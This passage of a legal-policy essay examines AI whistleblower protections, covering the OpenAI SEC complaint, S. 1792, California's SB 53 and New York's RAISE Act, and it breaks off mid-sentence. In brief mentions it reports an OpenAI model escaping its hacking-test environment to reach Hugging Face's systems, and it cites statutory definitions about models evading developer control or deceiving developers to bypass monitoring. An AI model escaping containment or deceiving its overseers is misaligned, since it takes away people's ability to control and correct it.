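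### The complaint to the SEC

The OpenAI whistleblowers filed their complaint in June and followed it on 1 July with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received a copy and passed it to reporters. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), the whistleblowers made these main allegations about the company's agreements:

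- Employees needed OpenAI's prior consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards from the government.
- The non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

A consent requirement would be particularly damaging, because an employee would have to tell the company before reporting it. This allegation is also the hardest of the three to check. The whistleblowers gave the agreements to the SEC as confidential exhibits. The release that OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024 let them provide information to government investigators and did not mention consent, so the alleged requirement may have come from a different agreement. The waiver of rewards is much better documented, because the release contained one. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower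 NDAs* reported that it was not immediately clear whether the agreements in the complaint were still in effect.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The response did not directly address prior consent or rewards.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. Its official text, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, provides that "no person may take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The rule prohibits enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, except for certain agreements about legal representation. The SEC also treats a waiver of rewards as an impediment, because it pays some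 informants and regards the money as an important reason people come forward.

OpenAI was privately held, but the rule's wording, "no person", does not distinguish between private and listed companies. The SEC had already applied the rule to a private company in September 2023, when it settled charges against Monolith Resources, an energy and technology business in Nebraska. According to the SEC (2023), Monolith's separation agreements required certain departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. The company paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

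*Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023), a note from the law firm Wiley, shows that the SEC needed little evidence of harm to act against Monolith. The company's agreements expressly allowed employees to file claims with government agencies. Only 22 agreements contained the waiver, the SEC had no evidence that Monolith had ever enforced it, and no employee had stayed away from the agency because of it. Under the SEC's approach, OpenAI's defence that it had never cancelled anyone's equity would therefore not have been enough. The whistleblowers also cited the SEC's first case of this kind, in 2015, when it fined the contractor KBR even though the company had agreed to correct its wording.

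Monolith settled, however, so its case shows how the SEC reads the rule, not how a court would. In *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop observed that the rule's wording could seemingly apply to anyone and asked whether the SEC's power extends that far. The SEC's authority over OpenAI would have been less doubtful than its authority over many private companies, because OpenAI had investors and paid its staff partly in share-like units.

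Fines alone would have had little effect on OpenAI. Monolith paid roughly $10,000 per agreement. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over a similar waiver signed by 148 former employees, or $1,000 per signer. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) described this as a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. If about 500 people had signed OpenAI's release, as outsiders estimated, the same rates would put the fine between $500,000 and $5 million. The whistleblowers' other demands might have had more effect. They wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI agreement with a non-disclosure clause, and to make the company tell all past and current employees that they could report violations of law confidentially and anonymously.

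The rule would have given the evaluator only limited help. She could have told the SEC that her company was using a misleading safety score to raise money from investors, and the company could not lawfully have used her confidentiality agreement to stop her. The rule would not have covered a report to another agency about biological weapons or any conversation with a journalist.

### Senator Grassley's questions

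On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman. Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July. He asked Altman to say by 15 August whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and to provide copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had granted it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time.

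The question about permission was the most useful, because records of requests for permission would have shown whether the alleged consent requirement was applied in practice. A count of zero would have been harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the requirement did not exist or that it had discouraged everyone from asking.

OpenAI responded publicly the same day. On X, Altman pointed to the terms the company had withdrawn in May. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a company spokesperson added that OpenAI's policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency, and that the company had updated its documents. Grassley's spokesperson said that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested. A week later, Warren and Trahan (2024), two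 Democratic members of Congress, also asked Altman for information about whistleblower protections.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since. When Senator Grassley's office was promoting his whistleblower bill in 2025, its *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentioned his letter to Altman but not a reply.

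### What companies have since put in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely adopted the principle on non-disparagement through written changes they announced in mid-2024. The main gaps are that the changes do not cover some mutual agreements and that OpenAI did not promise in its 2024 statements to let critics take part in every tender offer.

Companies have adopted the anonymous process only in part. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, describes an anonymous Integrity Line for employees, which the company had opened in April, before the letter. Under the policy, reports of possible legal or policy violations go to OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and "certain issues" may also reach the board's Audit Committee. Employees may contact regulators themselves. The signatories had asked for a process that would send reports to the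 whole board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.

OpenAI has since expanded the policy and given AI safety concerns their own section. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and, as AIWI noted, treats internal reports of them as legally protected from retaliation. Some companies keep their policies private, including xAI, which reported having an unpublished policy in Future of Life Institute's survey of AI developers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

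The principle on open criticism has had less success. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern proves unsubstantiated. But the company still bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The signatories had also accepted a limit on revealing trade secrets, but they wanted employees to be able to discuss risks openly with the public. OpenAI does not appear to have given staff written permission to use other confidential information in those discussions.

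No company appears to have promised in writing not to retaliate against an employee who publishes confidential information after other routes fail. Under OpenAI's October 2024 policy, the evaluator could have sent her first score to the Integrity Line or to a government agency. If she had received no useful answer and then given the score to a journalist, the policy would not have stopped the company from dismissing or suing her.

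## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 to December 2026

A company can change its own policy on raising concerns at any time, so a statute that employees could enforce in court would give them a firmer guarantee. On 15 May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced S. 1792 to create such a statute, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as cosponsors. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) credits the dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027.

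### What an employee could report

The ten-page draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", and much depends on its definitions.

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology, roughly anything at or beyond the state of the art, by theft or other means. The weak protection against espionage described in Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI would fit the definition of a vulnerability well.

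A model that escapes on its own does not fit the Act's definition of an AI security vulnerability well. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking abilities and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the danger and told the government. The flaw would have counted as an AI security vulnerability only if someone could also have used it to obtain the model. Otherwise, the employee would have had to show an AI violation.

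"AI violation" has two meanings:

- any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The danger standard would help the evaluator most, because she would not have to name a law her company had broken. She would only need to reasonably believe that the company's conduct met the definition, even if experts later decided that the second test run was fairer.

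However, the bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, a condition that the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees does not have. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, call the wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They warn that an employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as proof that the employee was not protected. They also argue that the employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This somewhat overstates her burden, because she would need only a reasonable belief in each.

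The evaluator could probably meet that test, because her managers responded to the first score only by ordering the second run and publishing its result. The company would answer that repeating a surprising test is a good response. She could reply that the new conditions made the model look weaker without making it safer.

An employee who reports a danger before anyone else knows about it could have less protection. When the evaluator submits her first score, her managers have had no chance to respond, so they have not yet failed to respond. If they dismissed her that afternoon, the company could argue that her report did not concern an AI violation. A court might well reject such a harsh reading, but deleting the extra words would remove the risk.

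### How specific the danger must be

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, so courts would probably look at earlier cases about federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The case concerned the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling a newspaper that a shortage of officers endangered the public, and who later got the job back.

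The evaluator's case is strong on seriousness and timing but weaker on likelihood. As under New York's law, her difficulty would be that the harm depends on an unknown person, and her best evidence would be the company's own threshold. She would not have to show that the harm was certain, because the bill refers to a danger that AI "may pose".

Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, but California's 2025 AI law uses a narrower standard of catastrophic risk. Bullock and Arnold expect that highly speculative fears about future models would probably still not be protected.

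### Who has protection, and whom they may tell

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. An "employer" is anyone engaged in commerce who pays them for work, so it does not have to be a large company or an AI developer.

The bill's payment requirement leaves a gap for outside testers. Developers sometimes give specialist organisations access to a model before release without paying them. The bill would stop such an organisation from dismissing a tester who reported the developer to a regulator. It would not stop the developer from ending the organisation's access to its models, which might silence everyone there more effectively. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

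Sarbanes-Oxley shows how much these definitions can matter. Gitau and colleagues report that narrow readings by the Labor Department led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Grassley had written the whistleblower provision with Senator Patrick Leahy, and he objected. Congress extended the protections to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

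An employee could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. She could go to Congress without warning the company first. She could also report internally to her supervisor or to someone else "working for the employer" whom she reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. It is less clear whether she could report to an outside board member, who has authority over the company but may not work for it in the ordinary sense.

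The bill does not create an office to receive AI reports or require any recipient to act. The evaluator could safely give her first score to a senator, but the senator might have nobody who could interpret it, and the company could still release the model three weeks later.

Journalists are not on the list, so the bill would not prevent her dismissal if she gave the score to a newspaper, even if she had already reported it to the government and heard nothing. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure when earlier reports had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger was imminent and serious, or when using the official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong for federal employees, as the Park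 Police case shows, but it is more accurate for the private sector.

### Trade secrets and classified information

The bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information to a permitted recipient. The word "lawful" could cause difficulty when the information is secret for a reason other than a contract.

Trade secrets are the more likely problem for the evaluator. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence. S. 1792 defines a failure to respond to a serious danger as an "AI violation", but it does not make that failure illegal. She might therefore be protected from dismissal and still face a trade-secrets lawsuit over the same report. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, since the bill also forbids employers to discriminate against former workers, but an express immunity would be safer.

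OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the conflict with trade secrets as one of the main trade-offs in this kind of law, and says the bill protects employers' legitimate interests. The bill's limited list of recipients supports that view, because an employee could not use the bill to justify sending test methods to a rival or posting them online.

The bill has no procedure for classified information. A commercial company's biology score would not normally be classified, but some of the material might be if government experts supplied questions or helped run the test. Giving classified information to someone without the right clearance can be a crime, so it would probably not count as a lawful act. The evaluator would have to find an official cleared to receive it, and the bill does not name one. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect some public disclosures,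 but not disclosures of classified information.

### What happens after a dismissal

As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If there was no final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the route to court protects whistleblowers from the long delays common in administrative cases. The bill uses the rules of proof that Sarbanes-Oxley took from the airline statute, and these rules favour the employee.

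An employee who relied on the bill's six-year limit might lose her claim after 90 days. The Legal 500 describes a six-year period for filing a claim, and Gitau and colleagues give six years from the retaliation or three from discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later. But the bill applies those limits to lawsuits, and an employee must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. For that complaint, the bill adopts the procedures of the airline statute, which allows only 90 days. Congress could fix this by writing a separate deadline for complaints into the bill, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley.

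An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

Double back pay may not be generous for people paid largely in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If half of an employee's pay is equity and a court counts only her salary, doubling the salary gives her only what she would have earned in total. She would also miss any rise in the value of the shares.

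Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows a court to restore vested equity and to count equity that has not yet vested, but they call the case law unsettled. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, for example, a court held that stock options were not "wages". S. 1792 also permits "any other appropriate remedy", which could cover equity, but an employee deciding whether to report would not know how a judge would use that power.

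Under the bill, employees could not sign away their rights, and employers could not force them into private arbitration before they sought relief. These terms would have overridden the clause in OpenAI's 2024 release that waived whistleblowing and retaliation claims, at least for reports that the bill protects.

### What critics would change

Most published criticism comes from people who want a stronger bill. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* with Arnold, said on the Lawfare podcast *A Right to Warn* that, at most, one could criticize the bill for not going far enough.

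Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the bill. First, they share the worry about outside testers. Second, they want Congress to state that taking back equity is unlawful retaliation, citing Kokotajlo, who by their account risked nearly $2 million when he refused OpenAI's terms. Third, they object that the bill would make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against an employee who has already made a protected report, but would not stop a company from writing one that frightens other employees out of reporting.

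The evidence for this last objection is good. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that found sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. SEC Rule 21F-17 makes obstructing a report a violation in itself. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. If Grassley's bill had such a rule, someone could have challenged OpenAI's paperwork before any employee lost her job. Congress would also have to decide who enforces the rule, because S. 1792 gives no agency that task.

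Gitau and colleagues propose several other changes, most of them modelled on existing or proposed laws.

| Problem | Proposed change | Model |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to prove why an employer acted | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report, unless it proves otherwise | California's SB 497 |
| Losing a job can mean losing a visa | Treat withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and offer work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years | The proposed POWER Act |
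| Back pay is a small cost for a large company | Fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation | None named |
| The company pays, not the manager responsible | Prison for wilful retaliation, up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger | Oklahoma and California labour law |
| A case may take years | Court orders that keep the employee in her job meanwhile | California labour law; the federal Mine Act |

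The visa proposal addresses the risk that an evaluator on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, would have to leave the country long before she won her case. The criminal penalties are harder to justify because two managers can honestly disagree about whether a danger was specific, and the threat of prison might lead a company to avoid disciplining a whistleblower even for unrelated misconduct.

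Almost no one appears to have argued publicly that the bill is too broad or premature, although its text provides some grounds for objection. It defines AI to include any system that learns from data and improves, and it covers every employer in commerce. A warehouse worker who reported that scheduling software had broken federal wage rules could perhaps claim double back pay under a law intended for people who build advanced models. The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation systems, but does not specify how common a product must be. Congress could limit the law to developers of advanced models, but that would leave out employees at companies that use those models dangerously.

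An opponent could also argue that Congress should decide what developers must do about a dangerous test result before it protects people who report developers for not doing it. Without such a duty, a jury would have to decide what response was "appropriate". This is a reasonable criticism of the wording but a weaker reason to delay protection, because deleting the words would leave the jury with the narrower question of whether the employee reasonably believed there was a serious danger.

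### The bill's progress through Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day Grassley introduced it (U.S. Senate, *S. 1792*, 2025). House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. In a statement published by Senator Chris Coons's office (2025), Grassley argued that whistleblowers are one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace with the industry.

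In June 2025, 22 whistleblower and AI groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to Senator Grassley's office. A committee chairman has great influence over which bills move forward, but a year later the supporters were looking for another way to advance the bill.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered what Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical" protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so provisions in it can become law without a separate vote. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies. Neither seems new, because S. 1792 already covered independent contractors and offered reinstatement and double back pay.

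A filed amendment may never get a vote. The Congressional Record lists at least 90 amendments to the defence bill, S. 4784, from 24 June 2026 alone. The clerk recorded each as "ordered to lie on the table", which means it stays on file unless a senator calls it up. No public source confirms that the Senate adopted the Grassley-Coons amendment or that the final defence bill contains its text. The Legal 500's November account of the Act does not mention the amendment.

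The Senate passed a narrower whistleblower bill, S. 4631, in May 2026. The bill, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), would amend the law for defence contractors' staff by replacing "an employee" with the broader term "a protected individual". It might help the evaluator if her company worked for the Defense Department, but the House would also have to pass it.

Pressure for AI legislation grew in September. Josh Hawley, a cosponsor of Grassley's bill, and Richard Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Later that month, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt almost certainly failed, because more than a month later The Legal 500 described it only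 as an attempt and the bill as still pending. It did not name anyone who had objected.

### The Great American AI Act and the dispute over state laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, is a much larger proposal with its own whistleblower section. Its named sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also cosponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The whistleblower section, Section 113, has the same heading as the main section of Grassley's bill, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". Sayidali and colleagues regard the draft as a step forward "to an extent" but consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

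The draft's sections on transparency and independent audits could also help an evaluator. They apply to frontier developers, which the draft defines as companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Auditors would check whether a developer complied with these sections and whether its safety framework was adequate. If the final rules required a company to disclose the first score, hiding it would violate federal law, and the evaluator could report that violation without proving that the danger was specific.

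But section 121 of the same draft is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". It is part of a wider dispute over preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. Supporters of preemption argue that developers should follow one national set of rules instead of many different ones. Grassley's bill contains no preemption clause, so an employee could use it alongside any state protection.

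Preemption could weaken state protections even if it never mentioned whistleblowers. Some state AI laws protect employees, and that protection would probably disappear if Congress overrode the entire law. Congress could also keep the employee protection but remove developers' duties. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of legal violations, so the evaluator there would again have trouble finding a violation to report. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups similarly warned that preemption would eliminate state AI safety standards with no federal ones to replace them.

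New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers as well as violations and applies to employers in every industry, so a federal clause about "model development" would probably not preempt it. The evaluator could therefore lose more protection to preemption in California than in New York. Congress could avoid most of the damage by adding a sentence that preserves state employment and whistleblower laws, provided it also replaced the state duties it removed.

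Gitau and colleagues point out that the definition of an AI violation in Grassley's bill includes breaches of federal law but not of state law. An employee who reported a breach of a state's safety rules would have federal protection only if she could also show a federal violation, a security vulnerability or a failure to respond to a serious danger. They recommend adding state laws on AI to the definition. Preemption would make that change less useful, because fewer state rules would remain in force.

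In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI rules. The order also directed agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with such rules, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". The order does not repeal state law, so employees keep their state protections unless a court strikes them down or a legislature weakens or repeals them to protect the state's funding.

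S. 1792, its House companion, S. 4631 and the Great American AI Act draft will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they have become law, as will any amendment that Congress has not adopted. The sponsors could reintroduce the same texts, but the bills would get new numbers and have to start again in committee. The executive order stays in force until a president revokes it or a court blocks it.

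## State laws since September 2025: California, New York and Illinois

While Senator Grassley's bill was in committee, several states passed their own laws for developers of the most advanced models. California was first, in September 2025, and New York, Connecticut and Illinois followed by July 2026. Three of these laws forbid retaliation against some employees. Three require developers to publish safety information, so an employee can cite a law when her company hides a result.

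### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to protect AI whistleblowers in 2024 with SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill. It would have protected employees who told the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law. This would have suited the evaluator, who has a dangerous score but no obvious violation to report. The bill also counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Critics had objected to its "heavy-handed mandates", according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

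A year later, the California Legislature passed a narrower bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

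### Whom SB 53 protects, and for which reports

The whistleblower clause protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, so the evaluator, whose job is to test for biological weapons, qualifies. An engineer who maintains the company's servers probably does not. The clause does not mention contractors, outside testers or former staff.

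Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers*, written before the bill passed, is consistent with this, since it describes protection for "employees" without limiting it to those who work on risk. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* also criticizes the law for leaving out most people who work at AI companies. The statute partly addresses these criticisms by keeping California's general whistleblower law available to everyone else.

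A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

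- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali and colleagues prefer the standard in Grassley's bill, which has no minimum number of casualties. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would not cover an employee who feared that a model could help someone poison ten people. Its minimum matters less for biological weapons, which could easily injure more than 50 people. The minimum also applies to the harm an employee fears, so she does not have to wait for anyone to be hurt.

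SB 53 is safer for her than the federal bill in one respect, because it does not require a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. It would protect her on the day she submitted the first score, before her managers had done anything about it.

The company's best argument would rest on the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Because the model had a search tool in the first run, the company could argue that the model had only found public documents. The evaluator would answer that the danger came from how the model selected, combined and explained them.

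She could also cite the company's safety framework. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". If the model scored above such a threshold, the company would struggle to argue that her fear was unreasonable.

### Where a covered employee can report

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not list journalists or state legislators as recipients.

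SB 53 also doesn't protect reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which is strange because the law has that office receive incident reports from developers and the public. If the evaluator told the office about a violation, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code should protect her, because it covers reports to any government agency. If she described only a danger, she might have no protection.

SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing a contract or policy that prevents a protected report. Grassley's bill would not stop a company from writing such a contract. SB 53's ban covers only reports to the listed recipients and reports that section 1102.5 protects, so the evaluator's employer could still forbid her to give the first score to a newspaper. Bloomberg Government overstates the ban when it says it covers confidentiality agreements that would bar employees from speaking publicly. SB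 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter to staff who test models for a defence agency.

California's law requires a large frontier developer to have an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must give the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation and its actions. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credited the law with providing a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

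This timetable is too slow for the evaluator, who might get her first update after the release. The directors might not see her report for three months. SB 53's rule on accused people applies only to officers and directors, so it would not stop a lower-ranking manager who ordered the second run from handling her complaint.

If she went to the Attorney General instead, her report would be exempt from public-records requests. The Attorney General could pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but would first have to strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety or security. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals for the employee reports it has reviewed.

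### What she could win

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins. The rules of proof match those in Sarbanes-Oxley, which favour the employee.

SB 53 also lets a whistleblower ask for a court order while her case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. When deciding on temporary relief, it must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The company cannot suspend an order by appealing, although it may still discipline her for unrelated conduct. Such an order could restore her job, salary and vesting schedule long before a trial.

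The clause's remedies add to those under other state laws, but it does not set an amount of damages and, unlike Grassley's bill, does not promise double back pay. SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. It does not apply to retaliation, so a company could face a much larger fine for publishing a misleading score than for dismissing the person who reported it.

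### How disclosure duties help employees outside the safety team

In 2023, the evaluator could not easily name a law that her company had broken. Under SB 53, she may be able to name three duties, if the company is a large frontier developer:

- It must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. A summary that leaves out the higher score may not comply.
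- It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It must follow its own safety framework. If the framework requires testers to give the model search tools or many attempts, the second run may have broken that rule.

The company would have a defence to the charge of making a misleading statement if it had acted reasonably and in good faith. It might argue that the first run exaggerated what ordinary users could do, but this would be harder to believe because the managers changed the test only after they saw a score they disliked. In any case, the evaluator would only have to prove that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

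Suppose a technical writer at the same company includes both scores in his draft of the system card, and a manager tells him to delete the first. SB 53's own whistleblower clause probably does not cover him, because he isn't responsible for assessing or managing risk.

He can still use section 1102.5, because publishing only the second score may violate a state statute. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of "employees who are not covered employees" to report violations under that section. He would have to show only that he had reasonable cause to believe the published account was misleading, not that the model was dangerous.

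The writer's position is weaker if the company tells the truth. If it published both scores, followed its framework exactly and released the model with poor safeguards because the framework allowed it, the evaluator could still report a danger, but the writer might have no violation to report. His position could also be weaker before the company publishes the misleading system card, because its lawyers could argue that he is complaining about something that has not happened.

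The new duties should also make it easier to report findings that include trade secrets. The immunity in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only confidential reports of a suspected violation of law, so the evaluator could not rely on it before these duties existed. If she now suspects that the company has misled the public in breach of SB 53, she and the writer both have a good case that the immunity covers them. The immunity would not protect them if they posted the test methods online.

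A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish its test results, and the $1 million penalty does not apply to it. But it is still prohibited from misleading people about catastrophic risk, so its employees can report misleading statements as violations. If a company has never trained a model above the computing threshold, none of these rules apply, and both employees have only the legal protections they had in 2023.

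A developer may also lawfully redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. A company could therefore withhold the details of a dangerous biology test and disclose that it had done so, but secretly changing a test score would be much harder to defend.

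SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but this duty would rarely apply to a test score. Even losing control of a model generally counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

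### New York's RAISE Act and the Attorney General's portal

New York's lawmakers used California's law as the framework for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (summary on JD Supra). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

New York's final RAISE Act probably does not protect employees from retaliation. The 2025 bill did, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* still lists protection for employees who report a risk of "critical harm". That phrase suggests an older text, because New York's law defines "catastrophic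 risk" almost identically to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawyers' summaries from autumn 2026 cover the Act's rules on publishing safety measures and reporting incidents but mention no employee clause. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law makes this omission less serious than it would be in California. It protects reports of danger as well as of violations, and the danger does not have to threaten more than 50 people. It also covers employees outside the safety team, so the writer and the evaluator would have the same rights in a New York office. From January, they could report a breach of the RAISE Act as a violation of law, and section 740 would protect them even if a court found the danger too speculative.

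New York has also made it easier to find the right office. On 17 September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct, as Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, reported. According to a legal note on Mondaq, her office opened a secure, confidential portal for the purpose. It named the laws it might use against companies:

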